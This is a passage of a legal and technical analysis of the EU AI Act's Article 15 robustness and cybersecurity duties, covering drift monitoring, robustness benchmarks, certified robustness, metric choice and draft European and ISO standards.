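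A hospital that replaces its scanner controls the change in the data and usually knows about it first, so it should check whether the new scanner meets the specifications in the system's instructions. Under Article 13, the X-ray company may have to include these specifications and must state the system's expected lifetime and any necessary maintenance, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. If the instructions do not mention scanners, the hospital can hardly be expected to recognise the problem, and more of the responsibility falls on the company.

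The hospital can detect some drift without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. The triage model flagged 13.5% of the 1,000 home images (90 correctly and 45 wrongly) and 8.7% of the 1,000 images from the new scanner (60 correctly and 27 wrongly). Chance would rarely produce such a difference, even though accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The hospital could see the drop in flagged images on the day it processed them, but it would not know whether the model was missing sick patients or fewer had come in. Radiologists would still need to check a sample.

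Slow drift is harder to catch. Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that kept only six months of logs could not compare this winter with the last one. The ISO draft would have organisations regularly collect data that represent current use and repeat the original robustness tests on them, more often where the risk is higher. For models that keep learning, it requires tests on both the new and the previous distribution, which would show whether a model had adapted to a new scanner but become worse on the old one.

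In its robustness guide, AESIA discusses the degradation of AI systems under the heading of systems that continue to learn. Frozen models also degrade when their surroundings change, so that part of the guide is relevant to their providers too.

Sometimes the data inside the product changes while the model stays the same. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises on credit and looks up answers in a collection of documents. Three weeks after its conformity assessment, the operator updates the collection, and the chatbot then invents answers to 9% of questions, up from 4%. The provider does not repeat the assessment, because updating the documents does not clearly count as a "substantial modification" under Article 43. Paul and Nandy propose software that compares the current documents with those used at the assessment and requires a new evaluation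 if they differ.

The example shows how a provider could overlook drift, but not that the Act permits this. The provider must still ensure consistent performance and monitor the system, whether or not a new conformity assessment is due. If 1,000 customers each ask one question, 90 of them now receive an invented answer, up from 40, and the provider has to find this out and respond. If the bank that uses the chatbot maintains the documents itself, it may share responsibility if the documents count as input data under its control.

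Under the Council of the EU's text of the 2026 amendment, older systems' exemption from these duties depends on their design staying unchanged. A frozen model can therefore stay exempt however much its patients, applicants or equipment change.

The monitoring duties also exclude sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities. The provider of the policing model may never receive the patrol records needed to detect the feedback loop, and the police, who have those records, may not know to compare recorded crime with the number of patrols. Before the sale, the provider could describe the loop in the instructions and build the comparison into the product, so that the police can run it without sharing their data.

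## How much robustness is enough

Once a provider has worked out which scanners, accents or attacks its system must withstand, it still has to decide how well the system must perform in those conditions. The X-ray company's triage software passes the test with the new scanner if the company accepts a fall in accuracy of up to two percentage points, but fails if it accepts only one. Article 15 describes the required level in three ways and gives no figure for any of them.

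### The levels in Article 15

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents, and paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient" to attacks, with technical solutions appropriate to the risks.

The most natural reading of these phrases together is that paragraphs 4 and 5 explain what "appropriate" means for robustness and cybersecurity. On that reading, the X-ray company could not defend its level of robustness as appropriate under paragraph 1 if it could easily have made the software more resilient, as paragraph 4 requires. For accuracy, "appropriate" is the only standard in the article, because paragraph 3 just requires the provider to declare the level it has reached.

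Nolte and colleagues consider the robustness duty stricter than the cybersecurity duty because paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible, while paragraph 5 lets the provider match its solutions to the risk. They explain the difference by arguing that providers have more control over accidents than over attacks. The X-ray company can find out which scanners its customers own and test the software on each, but it cannot control who attacks a hospital or how.

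Suppose retraining the model on images from the new scanner costs €200,000 and cuts missed cases from 40 to 15 per 100 sick patients. A second round costs €5 million and cuts them from 15 to 14. If "as possible" means whatever is technically achievable, the company must pay for both rounds. If the same two rounds protected against an unlikely attack instead, paragraph 5 would probably let the company stop after the first.

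The wording supports this ranking less than it seems to. Lawmakers weakened the requirement when they added "as possible" to a sentence that had originally required resilience without qualification. They did not add the phrase to paragraph 5, so one could read that paragraph as requiring resilience outright. That standard would be impossible to meet for many attacks, and the reference to appropriate solutions makes it unlikely that lawmakers intended it. Still, "as resilient as possible" is not obviously a higher standard than "resilient".

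Control is also an imperfect reason for the difference, because some accidents are harder for a provider to prevent than some attacks. The hospital decides when to replace a scanner, while the company controls much of the training data that a data poisoner would need to reach. A standard that depends on risk can also be very demanding when the risk is high, as it would be if an attacker could hide a stopped vehicle from the cameras in a road tunnel.

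A further objection is that "possible" may mean "reasonably practicable". Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* equates the related duty to reduce feedback loops "as far as possible" with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from safety regulation. Under ALARP, a company must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The X-ray company would then have to pay for the first round of retraining but probably not for the second, and the two paragraphs would require much the same effort.

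However, Teichmann also equates "as far as possible" with "in line with technical possibility", which is a different test. The second round of retraining is technically possible even if it is poor value. Until a court chooses between these meanings, a provider that rejects an effective measure because of its cost should record how much risk the measure would have removed.

### State of the art and acceptable risk

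Article 8(1) requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Teichmann understands this as the knowledge and technology reasonably available to practitioners. The required level of robustness therefore rises as better methods spread. If a new defence against altered images becomes common among makers of medical software, a company that leaves it out will need a good reason. Providers don't have to adopt every new method, however, because one that a single laboratory published last month would hardly count as "generally acknowledged".

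Teichmann expects authorities to ask what a competent company in the same field would have done. That comparison sets a very low standard when a whole industry does little to make its systems robust, for example if no maker of triage software tests for altered images.

Article 9(5) adds a requirement that does not depend on what competitors do. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining, or residual, risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. A system that performs well on old scanners therefore still fails the requirement if it poses an unacceptable risk on new ones.

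Teichmann writes that a provider should not deploy a system whose risk stays unacceptable even with state-of-the-art measures. In an example about an electricity grid, however, Teichmann suggests that a provider might call a risk acceptable because nobody yet knows how to remove it. The wording of Article 9(5) fits the first position better, since it limits the design measures to what is feasible but separately requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. A company with a fragile model and no better one available would have to add safeguards, narrow the intended purpose or keep the product off the market.

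Neither article gives a number for how much robustness is enough. Teichmann notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and expects providers to explain why a remaining risk is minor or outweighed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* finds that the Act imposes detailed obligations but offers limited practical guidance. The maker of a hiring tool usually carries out its own conformity assessment, so it is the first to judge whether the tool's risk is acceptable.

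A good reason not to write one number into the law is that the same detection rate can leave different residual risks, depending on how a hospital uses the software. Suppose the triage software detects 60 of 100 sick patients. At a hospital where radiologists read every scan the same day, the other 40 wait a few hours longer. At a hospital that sends patients home when the software labels them "healthy", some of the 40 may die.

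### What image classifiers achieve under attack

RobustBench keeps a public leaderboard of image classifiers and tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from the leaderboard in July 2026. The table gives the figures for the most robust model in each category.

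| Images | Largest permitted change | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per pixel (ℓ∞) | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.5 overall (ℓ2) | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per pixel (ℓ∞) | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per pixel (ℓ∞) | 78.8% | 62.1% |

These are the top-ranked models, but the average robust accuracy of the 98 models in the first category is 53.4%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so developers may have better ones that nobody has submitted. The rows are also hard to compare. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, yet its robust accuracy is higher, partly because the attacker is allowed to change each pixel only half as much.

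Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026) and Talluri both report that published defences often do considerably worse against attackers who adapt than their original scores suggest. Each score also covers only one kind of change. Talluri cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 16 models, nine types of attack and 20 attack strengths. When the researchers counted the most damaging attack in each case, the models did worse than random guessing.

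No model in the table withstands every permitted change, so a provider would have to rely partly on other safeguards to comply with Article 15(5). Even with those safeguards, 75% is not automatically acceptable for a medical product. The figure comes from photographs of animals and vehicles, and a provider would still have to show how the remaining failures could affect patients.

### What developers can prove

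Proven robustness is lower. Ladner and colleagues give results from November 2026 for classifiers trained to make verification easier. A verification program had 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images. The table shows the model with the highest certified accuracy for each data set and size limit.

| Images | Largest permitted change | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
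|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 per pixel | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The model in the first row may or may not be robust on the undecided images, so its true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. Time is an obstacle, because the program left 2,994 cases undecided across six models, and running them one after another would take about 35 days of computing.

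At the limit of 8/255, the certified accuracy of 35.5% and the leaderboard's 75.3% describe different models, so they are not lower and upper bounds for one model. The certified model is right on only 57.2% of unaltered images, compared with 93.6% for the leaderboard's model. A provider that wanted proof of robustness would therefore have to accept much lower accuracy on unaltered images.

Melis and colleagues explain where this choice comes from. Adversarial training uses the most damaging changes an attack can find, so it underestimates the worst-case loss. It tends to keep accuracy higher but produces networks that are hard to verify. Certified training overestimates the worst-case loss, which makes proofs easier but often lowers accuracy. They combine the two by training a network to match the answers of an adversarially trained one while keeping the range of its possible outputs narrow.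 Matching the answers gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than matching the other network's internal features.

Another approach builds the guarantee into the network. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output scores never move further than the input does. If s₁ is the highest score and s₂ the next highest, no change smaller than the following ℓ2 distance can alter the prediction:

> Certified distance = (s₁ − s₂) / √2

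In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters. At a distance of 1, these networks improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier ones. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that distance lets an attacker change every colour value by about two thirds of a brightness step. The leaderboard's ImageNet test is much harder because it allows changes of four steps.

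Proofs can cover natural changes to an input as well as attacks. One task in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe is to check whether a digit classifier stays correct when the digits slant. A second network generates the slanted images, so the proof covers only the variations that this network can produce. Another task concerns a robot whose camera moves slightly, with the movement limited to as little as one hundredth of a millimetre. A provider could use such proofs as evidence under Article 15(4), but they are still far from covering a change of scanner.

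The competition also includes a text task, in which a language model turns sentences and their paraphrases into lists of numbers and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies them. A verifier then checks every point in a box drawn around the paraphrases. The box may leave out a paraphrase that nobody generated. The proof also does not cover the language model, so most of a hiring tool built this way would be unproved.

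### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Article 15(1) requires both accuracy and robustness, so it matters to providers whether one comes at the expense of the other. Nolte and colleagues cite research on both sides of this dispute. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a simple problem in which the conflict is unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature that indicates the correct label with probability p, and many weak features that are each very slightly correlated with it.

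Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with a random spread of 1 and a lean of only 0.03. A model that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, because the random variation cancels out. But an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 reverses the lean, and the model is then almost always wrong. A model that uses only the strong feature withstands this attack, but its accuracy is 95%. If a model's error rate without an attack is at most δ, Tsipras and colleagues proved that:

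> Robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

When p is 95%, a model that misclassifies 1% of ordinary inputs can have at most 19% robust accuracy. No training method can avoid this limit, because it follows from the data.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in common image collections and found them larger than twice the usual limit on changes to an image. The permitted versions of a cat image therefore never overlap with those of a lorry image, and some classifier could label all of them correctly. The researchers attributed the loss of accuracy to training methods rather than to the images themselves.

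The two results are compatible. One describes data in which the useful signals are fragile. The other shows that a model could be both accurate and robust on certain photo datasets, but not how to train it. Neither settles whether such a model is possible for X-rays, where the difference between a sick and a healthy patient may be a faint shadow.

In practice, robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, so these averages are approximate.

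Making a model robust now reduces its ordinary accuracy less than it used to. On ImageNet, the average accuracy of robust models on unaltered images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.5% to 91.0%. Some of this gain may come from larger networks rather than better training methods. Researchers still treat the loss of accuracy as a problem to manage. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents a defence that loses some ordinary accuracy and calls this "a common trade-off in adversarial training".

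For a provider, it matters less whether the conflict is unavoidable in principle than whether available methods avoid it. Article 9(4) tells providers to consider how the requirements interact and to find an "appropriate balance" in meeting them. Suppose adversarial training lowers the triage model's detection rate on unaltered images from 90% to 85%, but raises it on attacked images from 40% to 65%. The hardened model detects more sick patients overall only if the share of images that attackers alter, q, is large enough:

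> q > a / (a + b)

Here a is the loss on unaltered images (5 points) and b is the gain on attacked ones (25 points), so q must exceed one sixth. Few hospitals face attacks on that scale. The company would probably protect more patients by securing the image archive and keeping the more accurate model.

The calculation has limits. It treats all patients alike, although an attacker may choose a particular victim, and nobody can estimate q with much confidence. For a hiring tool, q could also be much higher if hidden instructions in CVs became common. Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of each quality, so a provider can balance accuracy against resistance to attacks only above a minimum level of each, and excellent accuracy cannot justify very poor resistance.

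### How the choice of metric changes the result

Even if everyone agreed on a maximum acceptable drop, the provider could still influence the result by choosing the metric. The table shows five common metrics for the X-ray company's two sets of 1,000 images.

| Metric | What it measures | Old scanner | New scanner | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all images labelled correctly | 94.5% | 93.3% | −1.2 |
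| Detection rate | Share of sick patients flagged | 90.0% | 60.0% | −30.0 |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients not flagged | 95.0% | 97.0% | +2.0 |
| Precision | Share of flagged patients who are sick | 66.7% | 69.0% | +2.3 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of detection rate and specificity | 92.5% | 78.5% | −14.0 |

The model misses 30 more sick patients but raises 18 fewer false alarms, so it makes only 12 more mistakes in 1,000 images and its accuracy barely changes. A company that reported precision could truthfully claim that its model had improved on the new scanner. If each measure may fall by at most two points, the model passes on accuracy, specificity and precision but fails badly on the detection rate.

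The Act restricts this choice to some extent, because the metrics used in testing must suit the system's intended purpose. The triage software is meant to bring urgent cases forward, so a test that ignored the urgent cases it missed would be hard to defend. The choice is less obvious for a hiring tool, where the provider could measure whether the same applicants reach the shortlist, whether their order stays the same, or whether error rates stay equal between groups.

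Combining several results in one score also requires choosing a formula, and that choice can decide which model comes first. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results for two training methods, AWP and SOVR. AWP reaches 81.11% accuracy without an attack and 50.09% under attack, and SOVR reaches 81.90% and 49.40%. SOVR is ahead on the ordinary average, with 65.65% against 65.60%, but AWP is ahead on the harmonic mean, with 61.93% against 61.63%, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower figure. These differences are too small to matter much.

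The baseline also matters, because a provider could present the same model as having lost or gained accuracy depending on which model it is compared with. The leaderboard's most robust model in the ℓ2 category has an accuracy of 95.5% on unaltered images. In Bunzel's comparison, this is 4.0 percentage points below the best ordinary model but 0.2 points above an ordinary model of similar design.

No metric fully solves the problem, because each is an imperfect proxy for robustness. Research also provides developers with little guidance. Of the 74 papers that Roth and colleagues surveyed, 59 contained no advice on how developers should use such measurements when building a system, and only one contained a concrete recommendation for improving the system overall.

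### Declared metrics and official benchmarks

Article 15(3) requires providers to declare accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Declaring metrics shows users which ones the provider chose, but does not necessarily make the choice a good one. A hospital that reads "accuracy: 93.3%" will not find out about the 40 missed patients unless it knows to ask about missed cases.

The X-ray company could solve most of this by publishing four counts for each scanner: sick patients flagged, sick patients missed, healthy patients flagged and healthy patients not flagged. For the new scanner these are 60, 40, 27 and 873. The hospital could then calculate all the metrics in the table and apply them to its own mix of patients. Article 15(3) does not expressly require this, but it would take almost no extra work once the company had done the test.

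An official benchmark could go further by fixing the images, the changes made to them and the metrics before any provider sees the results. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage such benchmarks. The Commission's page on the article repeats this duty but lists no benchmark developed under it. Researchers built RobustBench and similar benchmarks. Neither these nor a benchmark encouraged by the Commission would create a presumption of conformity by itself.

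It is also unclear how far Article 15(2) covers adversarial examples if they belong to cybersecurity and not to robustness. The Commission would then have to rely on the paragraph's reference to other "relevant performance metrics" to encourage a benchmark like the RobustBench leaderboard.

RobustBench acknowledges that developers may adapt their defences to a fixed test such as AutoAttack, and that nobody can standardise attacks designed for one particular defence. It therefore accepts outside evaluations and reports the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. An official benchmark for Article 15 could likewise combine a common test for every product with additional attacks written for each one. It would also need new images from time to time, since a provider that knows the test set can improve its score without improving its product.

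## What draft standards and official guidance decide

Article 15 does not specify tests or pass marks, so providers will have to look for them in harmonised standards and guidance from authorities. Of these, only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. Most of the official texts place attacks under cybersecurity, as Article 15(5) does, but a draft international standard on neural networks treats resistance to attacks as part of robustness. The European standard on robustness is at too early a stage to settle where resistance to attacks belongs.

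### The Commission's request for ten standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. Accuracy is the sixth and robustness the seventh, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to join the work. A project proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, shows that cybersecurity is the eighth. The other seven are risk management, data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission later revised the request because it predated the final text of the Act.

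The separate entries suggest that paragraph 4 concerns accidents and paragraph 5 concerns attacks. The evidence is modest, because two standards on different subjects could still contain the same test.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes what each standard should contain. It gives its authors' views, not the Commission's official position. Like Article 15, it puts errors, faults and inconsistencies in the environment where a system operates under robustness, and data poisoning, model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks under cybersecurity.

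The brief also supports the view that the law regulates whole products. According to the brief, the cybersecurity standard is expected to set objectives mainly for the system, especially where protection of the model can't be relied on to work perfectly. For the X-ray company, such an objective could concern how many sick patients an attacker can push to the back of the queue, not only how many altered images the model gets wrong. The brief also recommends that the standards on robustness and cybersecurity refer to each other, which would help with weaknesses that either an accident or an attack can expose.

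### The draft standard on cybersecurity

The draft European standard prEN 18282 deals with attacks. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the public preview of the draft, contains the introduction, the scope, many of the definitions and the full table of contents. Only buyers of the draft can read the detailed requirements.

The table of contents follows Article 15(5) closely. It has a heading for each of the five items that paragraph lists, from data poisoning to model flaws. Under each are separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Another heading covers threats to generative AI.

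A chapter on testing requirements includes adversarial testing, with headings on choosing relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. These three topics correspond to parts of a threat model in machine learning. Other headings cover poisoning, confidentiality and red teaming. The X-ray company's robust accuracy of 45% would therefore be evidence for only one part of the chapter.

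The chapter's last section is called "Acceptance criteria". According to the draft's scope, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The preview does not show these criteria or whether they include any numbers. The section is less than a page long, which leaves little room for separate pass marks for X-rays, CVs and road tunnels.

The definitions are public, and they bear on several disputes about what Article 15(5) covers.

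| Question | Definition in the draft | Likely answer under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Is hidden text in a CV an attack? | Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in data that the system later processes | Yes |
| Does model theft count if no output changes? | Model theft is a confidentiality attack | Yes |
| Does data poisoning include documents that a chatbot looks up? | It includes data used during retrieval | Yes, although Article 15(5) mentions only training data |
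| Does a model flaw count without an attacker? | A flaw is a weakness "that is exploited", but a note adds that flaws exist independently of attacks | Unclear |
| Must the attacker be malicious? | Cybersecurity means resilience against "malicious third parties" | Unclear, because the introduction refers to "unauthorized" ones |

The draft standard uses the word "malicious", taken from Recital 76, while Article 15(5) uses "unauthorised". The difference affects a security researcher who manipulates a hiring tool without permission to expose a weakness, which is unauthorised but not necessarily malicious. A provider should follow the article, because a standard cannot narrow a legal duty. The difference may matter little for testing, since the same hidden text manipulates the tool whatever the sender's motive.

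The wording of Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, but the draft's scope covers "organizational and technical solutions", and its definition of a control includes both. However, an annex on organisational controls is only informative, so a provider can conform to the standard without following it. The preview does not show how many organisational measures the main requirements contain.

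The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of ordinary servers, to other standards. If the Commission cites the finished standard, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the requirements on weaknesses specific to AI, but will still have to show that its conventional cybersecurity is adequate.

The introduction also lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure, if it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. The X-ray company could use this rule if no available training method made its model resistant enough to altered images. It might then restrict access to the image archive and have radiologists check suspicious results. This flexibility is sensible because even the best image classifiers fail under some permitted changes, but assessors will find it difficult to judge whether a substitute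 is good enough.

On 7 May 2026, the draft entered its enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists its planned publication date as 12 January 2027. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed the draft as under development, which does not indicate how the vote went.

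CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up work on AI standards by skipping the formal vote that normally follows a successful enquiry, so a draft could go straight to publication. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, the first edition could keep the draft's unclear definition of an attacker even if several countries objected to it.

Publication in January 2027 would leave less than 11 months before Article 15 applies to hiring tools and other Annex III systems. In that time the Commission would have to review the standard and cite it in the Official Journal, and providers would have to adapt their products. By June 2026, only one standard written for the AI Act had been approved. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that this standard concerns quality management and that the Commission was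 expected to cite it later in the year.

### The search for a robustness standard

The robustness standard is further behind, and its number has changed. CEN and CENELEC first planned one "AI trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229, to cover five of the ten subjects: record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They then split it into two parts. Part 1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue (ISS, 2025). Another entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with a comment period ending on 6 January 2026.

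By July 2026 the plan had changed again. Portail Qualité listed Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, then registered two new projects, both titled *AI trustworthiness framework* and both with a start date of 4 August 2026. Part 4 (prEN 18229-4) covers accuracy, and Part 5 (prEN 18229-5) covers robustness.

The change has left misleading references behind. DIN's catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" for Part 2, but its abstract describes a standard on transparency. The entry lists a draft edition for January 2027, and a provider who ordered that draft because of its title would probably receive the wrong document. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* uses the new title for Part 2, "Transparency".

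DIN's entry for Part 5 contains no abstract or draft text. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 in a single paragraph, as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for all sectors. It is unclear from the titles whether Part 5 will cover distribution shift, set any thresholds or include attacks. One working group is responsible for Part 5 and another, which specialises in cybersecurity, drafted prEN 18282, which weakly suggests that Part 5 may leave attacks to that standard.

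The schedule is also a concern. The proposal for prEN 18282 refers to the AI Act's text of March 2024, so up to 26 months passed between the proposal and the enquiry. At that pace, the enquiry on Part 5 would begin in October 2028, after Article 15 has started to apply to both groups of high-risk systems. The drafters can probably work faster because they can reuse material from the old Part 2. But for hiring-tool providers to have a robustness standard in time, the enquiry, publication and the Commission's review must also be finished before December 2027.

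If the robustness standards are late, a provider could have a presumption of conformity for its defences against poisoned data but not for how well its system works with a new scanner. The provider would then have to justify its own robustness tests. The Commission could also fill the gap with common specifications.

### How draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 tests robustness

Providers can already consult a detailed procedure for neural networks in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft on statistical tests dated 8 December 2025. It is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.

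The procedure begins before the model is built. The provider describes the system's domain and the perturbations, or changes, that the system should withstand. The provider also chooses metrics and sets a threshold for each kind of robustness, with written reasons. If it cannot set a threshold at this stage, it must do so during development, after measuring how the system performs under normal conditions.

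Next, the provider tests each perturbation separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. Suppose the X-ray company allows the detection rate to fall by at most five points, from 90% to 85%. Blur lowers it to 86% and low contrast to 87%, so the model passes both tests. Images with both defects, which a worn scanner could easily produce, lower it to 71%, so the model fails the combined test.

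The provider must also compare the results for each part of the domain with the threshold for that part. Suppose 90% of sick patients are X-rayed on scanners where the detection rate falls by one point, and 10% on a scanner where it falls by 30. The average fall of 3.9 points would be within a five-point limit, but the fall on the last scanner would exceed it.

The draft contains several methods. Three of them lead to a decision on whether the system is robust.

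| Method | What the provider measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference in performance between normal and changed data | The largest acceptable drop |
| Targeted test | The share of test cases in which the system responds wrongly to a known change | The largest acceptable failure rate |
| Reliability estimate | The probability that a change will cause a failure | The largest acceptable probability |

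Two further methods, which examine how well a model separates its data and how curved its output space is, serve only to compare models.

Some targeted tests do not require labelled data, which makes them cheaper. One of the draft's examples is to swap neighbouring letters at random and check whether the output changes. The maker of a hiring tool could do this with 1,000 CVs. If 30 recommendations changed, the failure rate would be 3%, and nobody would need to decide which applicants were qualified. The test would not show whether the unchanged recommendations were right.

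Reliability estimates deal with rare failures. If a random change causes a failure with probability p, a tester who wants 95% confidence that p is below a certain value needs n tests without a single failure, where:

> n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Testing for a failure rate limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. The draft therefore mentions multi-level splitting, which searches for rare failures in stages. The tester first finds changes that bring the model somewhat closer to an error, then searches among similar changes for ones that bring it closer still. If, at each of four stages, one in ten changes passes, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. This method needs far fewer tests, but it could miss a kind of failure that the early stages never approached.

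Such a result supports a claim under Article 15(4) much better than one under Article 15(5), because an attacker does not choose changes at random.

After the tests, the provider may have to adapt the network to the customer's hardware, which can change how the network rounds numbers. The draft recommends checking that the adapted network still meets the thresholds. The repeat tests in operation use the same thresholds as the tests before the sale, so if the triage software's detection rate had fallen too far, the company could not conform simply by loosening them.

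The draft's concept of robustness includes both accidents and attacks, which the law treats separately. The draft describes the usual measure of adversarial robustness, which is the error rate when inputs can be changed by up to a fixed amount, and names projected gradient descent as one possible attack. The draft's broad concept supports the view that robustness is one property, but only as a technical term.

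The paragraph on attacks is also too short to be a good test plan. It does not require the tester to adapt the attack to the model's defences, so the X-ray company could follow the paragraph and still report a robust accuracy that is far too high. The adversarial testing in prEN 18282 may be stricter, but its details are not public.

If CEN and CENELEC adopted the ISO/IEC procedure in a European robustness standard, a provider might have to test against attacks under two standards. The provider could run one set of attacks and use the results for both, provided that the stricter standard determined the design. The legal effect would depend on which provisions the finished standard covered. European standards list these in an annex, called Annex ZA in prEN 18282.

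### Spain's guide to robustness

Providers in Spain also have non-binding guides to robustness and cybersecurity from their national supervisor, AESIA. It revised the robustness guide on 10 December 2025 (AESIA, 2025).

AESIA describes robustness through five properties, most of which also appear in the ISO/IEC draft:

- reliability, or consistent results;
- stability, which limits how far outputs change when inputs vary within a given domain;
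- sensitivity, which sets measurable limits on such changes, for example in the dose from an insulin pump;
- relevance, which concerns how strongly each input influences the output, and whether the right inputs do so;
- reachability, which concerns whether a system that acts in several steps reaches its goals and avoids failure states.

To assess robustness, the provider sets requirements and metrics, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the provider returns to whichever step needs correcting. AESIA does not prescribe thresholds, because it considers robustness inseparable from a system's field of application and intended purpose.

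One of its examples is a system that detects false reports. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each with random Spanish words, and checks how much the system's answers change. This is a useful first test because a single keyword should not make the system classify a true report as false. But in a 200-word report, the test would replace ten words, and if one of them were "not" or the name of the stolen object, a changed answer could be correct. Random words are also unlike the spelling mistakes and dialect that real people use, so the provider would need further tests.

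AESIA distinguishes local robustness, which concerns small changes to a tested input, from global robustness, which concerns every valid input. A local test might rotate a picture of a car by five degrees and check that the system still recognises a car. AESIA wants providers of high-risk systems to verify both kinds, in line with the state of the art for the type of model. Global verification is unrealistic for most large models, since even proofs for small changes to single images often fail or take too long. AESIA acknowledges this difficulty in its second example, where the provider of a system that recommends employees for promotion finds no suitable formal method and relies on statistical and empirical tests.

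The guide separates accidents from attacks in its legal structure but not in its technical advice. It ties robustness to Article 15(1) and 15(4) and leaves cybersecurity to another guide. Yet it describes cybersecurity as contributing to robustness by protecting the system from adversarial attacks, and it recommends combining several models partly because this can make evasion harder. This overlap doesn't make the advice harder for engineers to follow, but lawyers have to remember that evidence about evasion belongs mainly under Article 15(5), even if it comes from the robustness guide.

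AESIA also treats robustness as a matter for the whole product. It says that a system must be able to stop in a controlled way if it cannot guarantee adequate robustness. The provider should give the deployer dashboards of robustness metrics, and the deployer's staff should know enough to notice and report a decline. For the triage software, a dashboard could show the share of patients flagged on each scanner. These recommendations are more detailed than Article 15, and a company that informed hospitals in another way would not automatically breach the Act.

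AESIA plans to update the guide as standards develop and the Commission publishes guidelines. The guide's reference to prEN 18229-2 as the future foundation for assessing accuracy and robustness already needs correcting. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15. These guidelines carry more weight across the EU than one country's guide, but they do not bind the Court of Justice or create a presumption of conformity.

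### Whether general standards are too vague

CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for all sectors, and researchers disagree about whether that can work for robustness. The JRC brief favours a small number of general standards, with additions for particular sectors or technologies where necessary. It says a standard should specify how providers choose their metrics and under what conditions they test, because no standard can list every robustness technique or prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. The brief calls for these requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", and notes that a document containing only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity.

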